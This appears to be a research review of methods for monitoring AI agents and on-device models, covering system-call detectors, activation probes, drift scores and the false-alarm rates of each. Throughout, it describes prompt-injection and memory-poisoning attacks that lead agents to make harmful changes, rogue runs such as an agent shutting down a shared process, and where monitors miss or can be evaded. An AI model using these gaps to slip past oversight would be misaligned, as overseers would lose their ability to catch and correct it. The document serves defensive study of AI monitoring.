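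King and colleagues give their classifiers 86 numbers about each session. Fifty-seven come from system calls, such as counts of different operations and of distinct file paths, and 29 come from the prompt, the available tools and how the agent used them. No single number reliably separates harmful sessions from harmless ones. On the most informative system-call features, the median harmless session looked like the median harmful one, and the two groups differed only among the most extreme sessions. A classifier can combine many weak clues, but it may fail on work that its training data didn't include. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) cites a classifier trained on 35,000 synthetic traces that wrongly flagged 66.7% of harmless data.

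A language model can read the whole session and judge whether the agent's actions fit the user's request. It draws on general knowledge from its training, and a developer can add instructions and examples. King and colleagues gave their models 14 labelled sessions as examples, which improved the models' judgements. The researchers also had to shorten the evidence, because an average session produced about 3,500 recorded system-call events.

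This is the only detector in the list that could recognise the invoice instruction from its meaning. It can also catch harm that arises from a combination of steps. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a database and then sends an email outside the company. Each step may be acceptable on its own, but together they may leak confidential data.

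A language model often lacks information about what is normal for a particular user, though. It may raise an alarm about an invoice sent to an outside address when the address belongs to the user's accountant. *Know the Normal, Track the Attack* criticises an earlier system for lacking this information. One remedy is to let the model look up records of harmless behaviour, as a system called OMNISEC does, according to *ProvAgent* (2026). The hidden instruction that misled the agent may also mislead the model that reads the transcript. A detector that waits for the whole session can't stop any of the actions in it, and King and colleagues tested all their detectors on completed sessions.

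### A cheap filter before an expensive reader

Having a language model read every event from every device would be slow and expensive. In two-stage detection, a cheap statistical filter checks every session and passes only the unusual ones to the model. If the filter passes 2% of 10,000 sessions, the model reads 200.

Google's Agent Anomaly Detection, which was in private preview in September 2026, looks for abnormal behaviour in agents that companies run on Google's cloud. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes a first layer of statistical and small machine-learning detectors that flag sessions, and a second layer that reasons about the flagged sessions. A further layer can examine individual tool calls and their parameters. Snowflake's *Dangerous Activity Detection for AI Agent Trajectories* describes another two-stage system, which Snowflake uses internally.

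Help Net Security's *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* describes one session in Google's system. A user asks an agent to show an inventory 100 items at a time, and the agent calls the same tool repeatedly until it has retrieved the entire catalogue. The session contains no errors or explicit policy violations, but the first layer flags it because of the number and repetition of the calls. A language model then analyses the exchange, classifies it as systematic scraping, and reports a critical problem with a probability of 95%. That may be right, but an employee doing a stocktake might make the same request.

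The filter limits what the whole system can catch. If it passes on 80% of harmful sessions and the language model flags 90% of those, the system catches 72%. The invoice instruction scored 0.25, so it would never reach the language model, which could interpret it. A designer could reduce this problem by having the model check every change to certain files, whatever its score, though this would take more computation.

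Google's analysis runs separately from the live request path, so it doesn't delay the request. The application can retrieve the findings and use them to block later tool calls. That may be soon enough to stop scraping, which takes many calls, but a single `rm -rf` command could delete files before the findings are ready. Google's Gemini assistant uses a similar pair of stages before actions run. Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* describes a quick set of rules and a language model that check shell commands, scripts, file edits and outbound requests.

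Google's anomaly service would not currently work on a laptop or phone. It accepts only agents that run on Google's Agent Runtime, were built with its Python kit, and store their logs, including prompts and responses, in a US cloud region. On a device, the filter would have to run locally, use little battery, and take its events from the operating system or the agent's tool calls. It would also have far fewer sessions to learn from than a service with many users.

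The second stage is harder to move onto the device. A small language model there would use memory and power, and might judge less well than a large one. A large model on a server would need a connection and a copy of the user's private session. Either way, the agent would have to wait for an answer before doing anything irreversible.

### Why agents are hard to baseline

A baseline is most useful when normal behaviour is repetitive, but agents vary even on the same task. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) had an agent do one software task three times. The runs took 402, 222 and 259 seconds, and the agent changed different numbers of files and used a different strategy each time. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) repeated each task ten times on the same code and also found very large differences between runs.

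Some behaviour that looks like a fault is normal for an agent. In the *AgentCgroup* experiments, agents ran the same test command at least three times in a row in 28 of 33 tasks with one model and in 108 of 111 with another. The longest series had 56 repeats. A filter that flags repetition, as in the inventory example, would flag a lot of ordinary programming.

Different kinds of work also need different baselines. In Chen and colleagues' harmless sessions, coding agents changed an average of 0.15 files holding their own memory, instructions or configuration per session, while agents doing system operations changed 2.09. Using a separate baseline for each kind of work brought a modest gain in their tests, but it leaves less data for each baseline. On a personal laptop, the monitor would also have to identify which kind of work the agent was doing.

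Time of day is a weaker clue for agents than for people, because a user may well leave an agent to work overnight or schedule a job for 3 a.m. Exabeam, a security company, lists "after-hours high-risk usage from new locations" among the anomalies that its product can detect in AI agents. A monitor could check the agent's schedule before raising an alarm, but an attacker may have changed the schedule file.

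Updates can suddenly make a baseline wrong. King and colleagues trained detectors on sessions from Claude Code and then tried them on a different agent with a different model. One detector relied heavily on the number of distinct file paths in `/tmp`, the folder for temporary files. Claude Code wrote there in every session, but the new agent kept its tool results in memory, and 57% of its sessions had no such files. That detector's performance fell sharply, while the other three they carried over still worked acceptably. An update to a single agent could cause a similar change without affecting anything that matters to the user. Changing only the model can also shift the baseline. In the *AgentCgroup* tests, one model used 1.7 times as much processor capacity as the other on the same tasks.

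A baseline can last longer if it describes programs by what they do. *An End-to-End Framework for Functionality-Embedded Provenance Graph Construction and Threat Interpretation* (2026) labels the programs in a provenance graph with functions such as "browser" or "document editor", so a new browser needn't look like a new kind of program. The detector still has to relearn some normal behaviour after a big update. If it accepts everything it sees in the first week, an attack during that week becomes part of the baseline, but if it keeps the old baseline, the user gets a week of alarms about the new version. The agent's developer could supply a new baseline with each update, but it would reflect the developer's test tasks rather than the user's work.

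## How can a model running on a small device be checked from its inputs and internal state?

A doorbell camera, for example, might use a small vision model to label each picture as a person, an animal or a parcel. System calls contain almost no information about whether a label is right, so a monitor has to use the picture, the numbers the model computes before it produces the label, or the behaviour of the chip.

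### Scoring an unfamiliar picture

An out-of-distribution input differs from the examples the developer used to train or test the model. For the doorbell, it could be a scarecrow or a view through a fogged lens. The model always outputs one of its three labels, even for these inputs. Researchers have devised several scores that estimate how unfamiliar an input is.

The model gives each label *k* a raw score *z*ₖ, known as a logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

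*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

A monitor can calculate three scores from these numbers:

maximum class probability = max *p*ₖ

predictive entropy *H* = − Σₖ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ

energy *E* = − ln Σₖ exp(*z*ₖ)

Warning signs include a low maximum probability, high entropy (the probability is spread over several labels) and high energy (all the logits are low). Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed the maximum probability as a baseline for this task in 2016. Entropy goes back to Claude Shannon's 1948 work on information, and Weitang Liu and colleagues introduced the energy score to detect unfamiliar inputs in 2020.

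The logits below are invented. They are in the order person, animal, parcel.

| Picture | Logits | Maximum probability | Entropy | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A visitor in daylight | 6, 1, 0 | 0.99 | 0.06 | −6.0 |
| A visitor through a fogged lens | 1.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.51 | 1.02 | −2.2 |
| A scarecrow | 2, −3, −4 | 0.99 | 0.06 | −2.0 |

All three scores flag the fogged lens, but only the energy score flags the scarecrow. Each of the scarecrow's logits is exactly 4 lower than the visitor's. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the model still assigns a 99% probability to "person". The energy score also reflects the overall level of the logits. Real pictures rarely differ this neatly, and the energies of familiar and unfamiliar pictures overlap.

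Kimin Lee and colleagues proposed a different check in 2018, which measures distance from the training data. Just before it computes the logits, the model condenses the picture into a list of numbers called features, *f*. The developer runs the training pictures through the model once and stores the mean features μ꜀ for each label *c*, along with a matrix *S* that describes how the features vary together. The monitor then finds the nearest label:

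*D*² = min over *c* of (*f* − μ꜀)ᵀ *S*⁻¹ (*f* − μ꜀)

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance. If the features vary independently, it is the sum of each feature's squared distance from its mean, with distances measured in standard deviations. Suppose pictures of people have two features, with means of 10 and 4 and standard deviations of 2 and 1. A picture of a visitor with features of 11 and 4.5 scores 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, while a picture of a scarecrow with features of 14 and 1 scores 4 + 9 = 13. If the features followed a bell curve, only about 5% of pictures of people would score above 6.

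The matrix can take up too much memory on a small chip. With 4,096 features, it has about 16.8 million entries and needs 67 MB at four bytes per entry, but with 20 features it needs only 1.6 KB.

### How well the scores work

Researchers usually report a score's quality as AUROC, the chance that a random unfamiliar input looks more suspicious than a random familiar one. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. In the comparison of image detectors in *Catalyst* (2026), the maximum probability had an average AUROC of 0.91 over six sets of unfamiliar images. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, it still accepted 58% of the unfamiliar ones.

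In *TCUQ*, Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2025) ran a monitor on two microcontrollers, which are single-chip computers found in sensors and appliances. The smaller one, an STM32L432KC, has 64 KB of working memory. The monitor keeps the results for the last 16 pictures (or 20 for sound) and measures how much the model's probabilities and features have shifted and how often its label has changed. A small formula, fitted beforehand on labelled examples, combines these measurements with the model's current confidence.

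The monitor distinguished the model's right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.88 on handwritten digits (MNIST), 0.92 on spoken commands and 0.87 on small photographs (CIFAR-10). The plain network scored 0.75, 0.90 and 0.84, so the history helped a lot with digits and little elsewhere. The monitor scored between 0.84 and 0.93 at detecting unfamiliar inputs. G-ODIN, a specialised detector, scored slightly higher on photographs, at 0.95, but only 0.40 on the tiny digit model, which is worse than guessing. A detector's results on a large network are therefore a poor guide to its results on a small one.

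A monitor can also gain accuracy by waiting for more frames. *Vmem-φ* (2026) describes a Mahalanobis monitor written for microcontrollers. It monitors spiking networks, which are models that save power by passing brief pulses between their units. It computes four distances over 20 values each to keep the matrices small. On heavily corrupted input, its AUROC was 0.77 for single frames and 0.83 for windows of 64 frames, which cover about 3.2 seconds. That delay is acceptable for a doorbell, but a car at 50 km/h would travel 44 metres in that time.

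### Drift, and the missing answers

Checking a model by counting its mistakes requires the right answers, which a device in use seldom has. Every test picture in the laboratory has been labelled, but nobody labels the pictures a doorbell camera takes at home. The owner may correct a label now and then, but mostly when the mistake is annoying enough to notice, and an owner who never heard about a visitor can't report the missed alert. Some products do get the right answers. A phone keyboard, for example, can soon check whether it predicted the next word correctly, because the user types it.

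Without answers, a monitor can still test for input drift, a gradual change in what the model receives. It stores a reference sample from a time when the model worked well and compares recent inputs with it. A standard comparison is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

*D* = max over *x* of | *F*ref(*x*) − *F*new(*x*) |

Here *F*(*x*) is the share of pictures whose brightness is *x* or less. Suppose the doorbell stores the brightness of 200 early pictures, which takes 200 bytes, and compares it with that of 200 recent ones. If 10% of the early pictures but 35% of the recent ones are darker than level 80, *D* is at least 0.25. With two samples of 200, *D* would exceed 0.136 by chance about 5% of the time, so the monitor reports drift. This test compares the whole spread of values, whereas the cumulative sum test tracks a running total of departures from a mean, so it can also detect when some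 pictures have become darker and others brighter.

The 5% figure holds only if the pictures are independent. Two hundred frames from one cloudy afternoon are nearly identical, and a monitor that treats them as separate evidence will raise far too many alarms. The test also doesn't measure accuracy. Winter evenings darken the pictures, but the model may still label them correctly, and a new kind of parcel could cause errors without changing the brightness.

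*Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models* (Kaakai and Raffi, 2023) describes a check of this simple kind on single pictures. Renault had built a model to inspect welds on car axles, and the monitor used only the model's input pictures. The team found the levels of brightness and blur beyond which the model's performance fell sharply, and set the alarm to go off at those levels. LNE, an independent French testing body, tested the monitor on 11,000 images. It caught between 90% and 100% of the badly degraded ones, depending on the type of degradation, but 21% to 32% of its alarms were false (a precision of 68% to 79%). LNE counted an alarm as correct if the picture was badly degraded, whether or not the model had misjudged the weld.

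Lamaakal and colleagues tried to detect the fall in accuracy itself. They fed the model a stream of increasingly corrupted inputs and marked each point where accuracy over 100 inputs dropped well below normal. The monitor had no access to the labels. They scored it by AUPRC, which summarises precision across all thresholds and has a maximum of 1. On corrupted photographs, AUPRC rose from 0.28 at the mildest corruption to 0.80 at the worst. A slow decline could therefore go unnoticed for some time, though slight corruption also does less damage.

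Lamaakal and colleagues also let the alarm threshold follow recent scores so that it adapts to changing conditions. With their default settings, about a tenth of inputs will exceed the threshold even when nothing is wrong. If the lens stays fogged for a month, the threshold will adjust until scores from fogged images count as normal.

### Reading a language model's internal values

Scores built for classifiers suit language models less well. After "The weather today is", many words are reasonable, so high entropy over the next word needn't mean that anything is wrong. Researchers instead look inside the model. For every token (a word or part of a word), each layer of the model produces a long list of numbers called activations. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads them. The simplest kind is linear:

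score = σ( (1/*T*) Σₜ *w* · *a*ₜ )

The probe multiplies the activations *a*ₜ for each token by learned weights *w* and adds up the results. It then averages these sums over the *T* tokens and uses the function σ to convert the average into a number between 0 and 1. A developer trains *w* on labelled conversations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces probes to Alain and Bengio, who used them in 2016 to find out what information a network holds; the use of probes as alarms is more recent.

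McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to recognise conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. The probes used activations from one layer of Llama-3.3-70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, and were trained on conversations written by GPT-4o. On real and synthetic conversations from other sources, the probes reached an average AUROC above 0.91. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes cases, while the best language model used as a judge caught 55%.

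Certain words easily caused the probe to misclassify requests. It flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit, but stopped flagging it when the researchers removed the word "emergency". It could also miss requests that praised "responsible money laundering". The probe detects risky subjects rather than bad answers, so it would be most useful for choosing which conversations to examine more closely.

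A harder task is to predict what an agent will do next. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested whether probes could predict if an agent running Qwen2.5-7B would obey a planted instruction it had just read in a tool result. A probe that averaged over all tokens had an AUROC of 0.92. But at the threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed in at least one of up to ten attempts. A probe that read only the last token caught two. At the threshold meant to allow 10% false alarms, the last-token probe's actual rate was 18.7%. These results are a good reason to distrust an AUROC quoted alone, though one model, one type of attack and 38 cases are too few to prove that probes fail in general.

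Setting the threshold also takes data. To be 95% confident that at most a share α of harmless tasks will trigger an alarm, the developer needs at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − α) independent harmless tasks. For α = 5%, Gao gives a minimum of 59 tasks. A developer can easily gather that many, but a monitor that calibrates itself on one person's laptop might need weeks to do so.

A probe may stop working when the model changes. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out that a probe is tied to the internal geometry of one version of a model, and that earlier studies hadn't systematically tested whether probes still work after routine updates. A phone maker that replaces its assistant's model would have to retest the probe, and perhaps retrain it, before releasing the update.

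### A probe or a second model

A linear probe is attractive because it needs little computation. Llama-3.1-8B produces 4,096 activations per token at each layer. A probe on one layer multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the products, which takes about 8,200 operations. The model itself needs about two operations per parameter for each token, or about 16 billion for its 8 billion parameters, so the probe increases the computation by about one part in two million.

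The alternative is to have a second language model read the conversation and judge it. For 300 tokens, an 8-billion-parameter judge needs about 4.8 trillion operations, while the probe needs 2.5 million. If the device already runs a model of that size, the judge roughly doubles the arithmetic but less than doubles the waiting time, because a model reads text faster than it writes it. Memory may be the bigger obstacle on a phone. Even with its weights compressed to four bits each, a separate judge of this size takes up 4 GB, compared with about 16 KB for the probe. Using the same model for both jobs avoids storing a second copy, but the model may then have the same blind spots when judging as when answering.

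Probes also appear to add little delay. In *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), probes with 12.6 million parameters, far larger than a linear one, ran in under 1 millisecond, while an 8-billion-parameter model typically took 50 to 500 milliseconds to generate its text. Gao found that copying the activations out of the 7-billion-parameter model added no measurable delay to a pass of about 26 milliseconds. The copied values took up 4 to 41 MiB, depending on the length of the text. None of these timings was measured on a phone, where the probe and the model might have to take turns on the same busy chip, and the software that runs the model may not give other programs access to its activations.

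It is less clear whether probes or judge models work better. In preliminary tests in *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025), probes on a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model were better at spotting harmful prompts than the judge models GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-mini. McKenzie and colleagues found that the largest judge models did better than probes. All these judge models date from 2024 or early 2025, so a current one might do better, but it would probably have to run on a server.

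A device could use both a probe and a judge model. McKenzie and colleagues sent the judge only the conversations on which the probe was least certain. With one 8-billion-parameter judge, the pair performed as well as the judge alone when the judge read just 40% of the conversations instead of all of them.

### Hardware counters and power traces

The processor's hardware counters are appealing because they can be read without access to the model. But a vision model does almost the same arithmetic for a scarecrow as for a visitor, so the counts should barely differ. Counters are better suited to finding a damaged accelerator, another program using too much memory, or malicious code running alongside the model.

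Darvishi (2026) tested counters as part of a larger monitor in *From Sensors to Silicon*. The prototype ran three vision models on a ZCU104, a development board that combines ordinary processors with programmable circuits. Darvishi introduced sensor faults, unfamiliar data, hardware faults, heavy loads and network trouble, alone and together, and the monitor had to identify exactly which were present. For one of the models, the monitor was right in 69.8% of test episodes when it used only the model's outputs and uncertainty. Adding counters, memory traffic, temperature, power and other signals raised this to 80.7%, and the complete method reached 92.7%.

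These results support combining signals, but they don't show how much the counters contributed. The results come from one board and from faults the experimenter chose, and Darvishi calls some of the accuracy figures for pairs of faults "provisional". Using counters alone to detect a model's wrong answers is still more of a proposal than a tested method.

Power use can reveal more, because the current a chip draws depends partly on the values it processes. *AdvScan* (2026) uses this to detect adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has subtly altered to fool a model. The chip measures its own power use 5,000 times while the model runs, and the detector compares these measurements with those from normal runs. On two STM32 microcontrollers, it reached 99.984% accuracy and took about 2.6 milliseconds. The device can hold back the model's answer for that long, so nothing acts on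 it before the check finishes. A scarecrow is a different problem, because no attacker has altered the picture.

### What the checks cost on small hardware

A score that reuses the model's normal calculation usually adds little computation. *Anomaly Detection on Resource-Constrained Devices with Reservoir Computing* (2026) tested a detector for sensor data on a NUCLEO-F401RE, another microcontroller board. Computing one Mahalanobis distance at the end of each recording added less than 1% to the running time. The energy figures are estimates from the chip's datasheet, which lists 22.6 milliamps at 3.3 volts, or about 75 microjoules per millisecond of work.

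Scores that need several model runs take much more computation. Some methods run the model repeatedly with random parts switched off, and others measure how much the outputs of several separately trained models differ. *Robust Remote ECG Monitoring under Energy Constraints* (2026), which studies heart monitors on a small NXP chip, estimates the energy such scores use by multiplying the energy of one run by the number of runs, which is 512 for one score. On Lamaakal and colleagues' smaller chip, the multi-model methods for photographs didn't fit in memory. On the larger chip, their own monitor was faster than an ensemble that uses early outputs from inside one network, but they give the saving as 27% in one passage and 29% to 43% in another, so the finding that it was faster is more reliable than the size of the saving.

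Larger boards leave more room for monitoring. Darvishi's monitor raised the time per inference from 12.8 to 13.2 milliseconds and the energy from 64.0 to 66.6 millijoules. A full diagnosis, however, took 41.5 milliseconds, long enough for the model to process three more pictures. *Cycle-Aware Autoencoder with Cross-SignalConsistency for Railway Door Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports 4.98 milliseconds per check and under 34 MB of graphics memory on a Jetson AGX Xavier, an embedded computer with a graphics processor. That detector monitors train doors, but a network of its size (560,000 parameters) could also monitor a model's inputs.

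### What a closed product allows

The doorbell's maker can use any of these checks, but an owner or outside tester can use only the ones the product supplies data for.

| Check | What the monitor needs | Possible from outside a closed product? |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness, blur or input drift | The inputs | Yes, if the product shares its camera or sensor feed |
| Maximum probability, entropy | A probability for every label | Only if the product reports more than the chosen label |
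| Energy | The logits | Rarely |
| Distance from training features | Internal features, and statistics from the training data | No |
| Activation probe | Activations for every token | No |
| Second model as judge | The text of the conversation | Yes, if the monitor can read it |
| Hardware counters | Deep access to the operating system | Sometimes on a computer, rarely on a phone |
| Power trace | A way to measure the chip's current | Yes, with physical access or a suitable chip |

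Feature distances and activation probes require the model's weights, or a connection that the maker has built in for the purpose. Energy needs only the logits, but a tester can't recover them from the probabilities because softmax discards their overall level, which is why the visitor and the scarecrow looked identical at 99%. Someone who downloads Llama or Qwen to a laptop has the weights and can attach a probe the same day, but the owner of a phone with a built-in assistant depends on the manufacturer to have done so.

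## How well does detection work, and how many false alarms does it raise?

A detector's true positive rate (the share of harmful cases it flags) means little without its false positive rate (the share of harmless cases it flags), because a detector that flags every session will catch every attack. Chen and colleagues measured both rates for nine detectors on the activity of the same agent.

### Nine detectors, one agent

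The agent was a simplified version of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, running on Linux virtual machines. Its tasks were coding, answering research questions, system operations and general assistance. The detectors that learn normal behaviour trained on 176 harmless runs. Chen and colleagues counted false alarms on 60 new harmless runs. In 32 of these, the agent changed its own memory, instructions or settings as a normal part of the job, and in the other 28 it did not.

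They also collected 55 attack runs, each containing a malicious change to those same files. In 35, planted text led the agent to make a change that persisted. In the other 20, the researchers made the malicious change themselves with the agent's permissions, to find out what a detector can do once an attacker already controls the agent.

| Detector | What raises an alarm | Attack runs caught | Harmless runs flagged |
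|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | Any change to the agent's own files | 52 of 55 (95%) | 32 of 60 (53%) |
| Falco | A change that breaks a fixed rule | 43 of 55 (78%) | 21 of 60 (35%) |
| STIDE | An unfamiliar sequence of system calls | 55 of 55 (100%) | 58 of 60 (97%) |
| UNICORN | An unusual provenance graph | 35 of 41 (85%) | 35 of 47 (74%) |
| Deviation score, one baseline | A write of unusual size or timing | 19 of 23 (83%) | 10 of 60 (17%) |
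| Deviation score, baseline for each kind of work | The same | 20 of 23 (87%) | 7 of 60 (12%) |
| Logistic regression | A learned combination of features | 15 of 23 (65%) | 7 of 60 (12%) |
| Decision tree | A learned series of yes-or-no tests | 15 of 23 (65%) | 3 of 60 (5%) |
| FIGS | The sum of several small trees | 13 of 23 (57%) | 3 of 60 (5%) |

The totals differ because some detectors couldn't produce a result for every run. UNICORN failed to process some of the graphs. The last five detectors need to measure how much a write changed a file's size, which was possible in only 23 of the 55 attack runs.

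STIDE caught every harmful run, but it also flagged 58 of the 60 harmless ones, so its alarms are almost useless for telling the two apart. AIDE flagged 32 of the harmless runs, exactly those in which the agent had changed its own files.

The decision tree looks much better on the runs it could judge, where an attack was about 13 times as likely as a harmless run to set it off. However, it caught only 15 of all 55 attacks (27%). Chen and colleagues count 32 of the 55 as outside the method's scope, not as misses. That is a fair way to compare methods, but someone relying on the decision tree alone would have received no alarm for those 32 attacks.

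The figures are also less precise than 60 harmless runs would suggest, because the agent did 20 tasks three times each, and repeats of one task tend to produce the same result. Allowing for this, Chen and colleagues give a 95% interval of 0% to 13.3% for the decision tree's false positive rate and 33.3% to 73.3% for AIDE's. There were only five test tasks for each kind of work, too few to show reliably which kind causes the most false alarms. The researchers chose the four kinds to contrast with each other, not to represent what people normally do with agents. They also tested only one agent, and another might change its files much more or less often.

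### Enough evidence, too little context

The collectors recorded no lost events in any of the harmless runs and identified the file behind every relevant change, so missing data doesn't explain these results.

Chen and colleagues paired 21 of the attack runs with 21 clean runs of the same tasks. In all 42 runs, the system's records identified the changed file and showed that the agent had changed it. In 13 of the pairs, the text that the attacker had poisoned came from a file, so the records could also show whether the agent had read that file before making the change. They showed that it had in 12 of the 13 attack runs and in all 13 clean runs. An investigator could therefore tell who had changed what, and usually where the text came from, but this information would look the same for an attack and for ordinary work.

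The authors conclude that operating-system data captures enough activity but not the context needed to judge it. They suggest giving detectors more information, such as what each file is for, what task the agent is doing, and whether it should be updating its memory at that point. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, and they say their results don't establish which combination of information would be enough. They also didn't test giving a language model both the new text and the user's request, which would provide much of the missing context.

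A similar problem arose in a separate experiment that used records of tool calls instead of system calls. Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, tested an alarm for agents that read something from memory and then send a message. An agent does this when it obeys a poisoned memory, but also when it looks up a colleague's address before emailing her. Across 13 models, the alarm went off in 24.7% to 57.6% of harmless sessions that used memory.

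### When harmful sessions are rare

A false positive rate of 5% may sound tolerable until one considers how many sessions are harmless. Precision, the share of alarms that turn out to be real, depends on the detector's two rates and on π, the share of all sessions that are harmful:

precision = (π × true positive rate) / (π × true positive rate + (1 − π) × false positive rate)

Suppose a company monitors 20,000 agent sessions a day. This is realistic for a large business, since Snowflake, a cloud data company, processes about 18,000 records of its own agents' work daily. Suppose also that the detector flags 5% of harmless sessions, as the decision tree did, and that one session in 10,000 is harmful. This last figure is purely an assumption, and the real share could be much higher or lower.

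An average day would have two harmful sessions and 19,998 harmless ones. The detector would raise about 1,000 false alarms and at most two real ones, so at most 0.2% of its alarms would be real. If each alarm took five minutes to check, the company would need about 83 hours of staff time every day.

The next table keeps the same assumptions but varies the false positive rate. It generously assumes that the detector catches both harmful sessions.

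| False positive rate | False alarms a day | Real alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,000 | 2 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 200 | 2 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 20 | 2 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 2 | 2 | 50% |

For even half of its alarms to be real, the detector would need a false positive rate 500 times lower than the decision tree's. By the formula Gao used for probe thresholds, a developer would need about 30,000 independent harmless sessions without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the rate was this low (0.01% or less), whereas Chen and colleagues had 60 harmless test runs.

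A single laptop produces fewer alarms, but the same proportion of them are real. Someone who runs 20 agent sessions a day would get about one false alarm a day and, at best, one real alarm every 500 days. Many people would probably switch the monitor off before the first real alarm.

### Why test results look better

Most tests of detectors include a far higher share of attacks than a monitor would meet in practice. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven evaluations of detectors that read records of agents' actions. In the test sets that mixed harmful and harmless cases, 16% to 86% of cases were attacks or other anomalies. None of the evaluations varied this share to test how well detectors work when attacks are rarer.

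Precision can fall sharply when failures are rare. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested detectors of failed agent runs on a set in which 87% of the runs had failed, and their precision was between about 97% and 99%. One of these detectors caught 63% of failures at a false positive rate of 10%. With the same rates, its precision would be 25% if 5% of runs failed and 6% if 1% did.

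Even a detector with much lower error rates would raise mostly false alarms if rogue runs were rare. In *StepShield* (2026), a language model acting as judge caught 95.4% of rogue agent runs and flagged 5.6% of harmless ones. A set of fixed patterns caught 86% but flagged 78% of harmless runs. Rogue runs made up 8.1% of the test set, and at that rate about 60% of the judge's alarms would be real. If only one run in 10,000 were rogue, under 0.2% of its alarms would be real.

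Precision also depends on how closely the harmless sessions resemble attacks. Abbasi and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the AgentDrift collection of artificial agent sessions. It flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions, but 39% of "hard negatives", which are harmless sessions chosen because they resemble attacks. If 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if they were all hard negatives. A system administrator's laptop would presumably produce more hard negatives than one used for writing essays.

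Some detectors do well in a test because they learn a quirk of the test data. Abbasi and colleagues built one that read the full text of sessions and was almost perfect on AgentDrift, with an AUROC of 0.999. The string "2026" appeared in 74% of the harmless training sessions but in fewer than 5% of the attacked ones, and many other words gave similar clues. The same detector scored 0.52 on a different collection, AgentDojo, little better than guessing.

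New tools can also cause false alarms. When Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of all the tools their simple classifier had learned, its false positive rate rose from 19% to 66%. This could easily matter on a personal computer, where people often install new programs. The false positive rate of a different detector, trained with some tool names hidden, stayed between 5% and 7%.

A detector that isn't trained on a particular collection can avoid some of these problems, but its false positive rate can still vary widely between collections, even with a current model. AlignmentCheck is a published set of instructions for having a language model check whether each of an agent's actions serves the user's request. Running on Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, it flagged 88% of hijacked sessions and 3.8% of harmless ones in AgentDojo. In AgentDrift it flagged about the same share of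 attacks but 31% of harmless sessions. If 2% of sessions were attacks, 32% of the sessions it flagged would be attacks at the AgentDojo rates, compared with about 5% at the AgentDrift rates.

A language model used as a second stage can reduce false alarms. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested this on security alerts in two-day runs that included harmless but unusual events, such as a reorganisation and a holiday. The model cut false alarms from about 33 a day to about three, but it also dismissed between a third and a half of the alerts that showed a real attack. Of the 39 attacks that the earlier detectors had caught, between 12 and 17 disappeared from the queue completely. A company might accept these missed attacks if its staff would otherwise ignore the queue.

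### Snowflake's 610 flagged sessions

Snowflake has published figures from real work rather than a test collection. Its staff reviewed 610 internal sessions that a detector had flagged:

| Result of the review | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed detection | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate detection | 2 | 0.3% |
| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised engineering or security work | 561 | 92.0% |

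Even if every unresolved case were real, only 49 of the 610 flags, or 8%, would have been correct. Much of the authorised work, such as checking permissions, troubleshooting, or reviewing the company's own defences, can look a lot like an attack. Snowflake found that neither the type of action nor the model's confidence was a good substitute for context. Chen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from system calls.

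Snowflake says that these figures don't measure accuracy in production, because the detector had selected the sessions for review. The figures also don't measure how many harmful sessions the detector missed. They come from the company's own account of its cloud platform, published to introduce a feature that it plans to offer customers. Monitoring a laptop could be easier or harder than monitoring that platform.

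Snowflake reports that its internal system flags fewer than 0.2% of the roughly 18,000 records it processes daily, or fewer than 36 a day, which suggests that the number of alarms can be kept manageable. In a trial on about 12,000 records from engineering staff, the system flagged three people. In the one real case, an agent had shut down a process for everyone using a cloud workspace. The other two people were doing software development that looked like network mapping.

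In a separate trial with staff who attack the company's systems to test them, the monitor at first found something risky in every participant's work. Once it took account of what they were allowed to do, it issued no alerts. An employer can supply information about job roles and permissions, but a monitor on someone's own laptop would usually have to infer what the owner wanted from the conversation with the agent.

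### Finding malicious code in model files

Detection from system calls works much better when the question is narrower. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, tried to find malicious code hidden in downloadable AI models. People share models through sites such as Hugging Face, and some file formats allow a model to run code as soon as a program loads it. The harm comes from code someone put in the file, not from the model's answers.

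The ModelShield tool loads each model in a separate process, gives it a made-up input if it needs one, and records the resulting system calls. It traces each call to the step in loading or running the model that caused it, even when the call comes from another process the model started. It then looks for 195 patterns of harmful behaviour. Each pattern is a series of actions, so reading a sensitive file doesn't trigger an alarm unless the model then does something harmful, such as sending the contents to an outside server.

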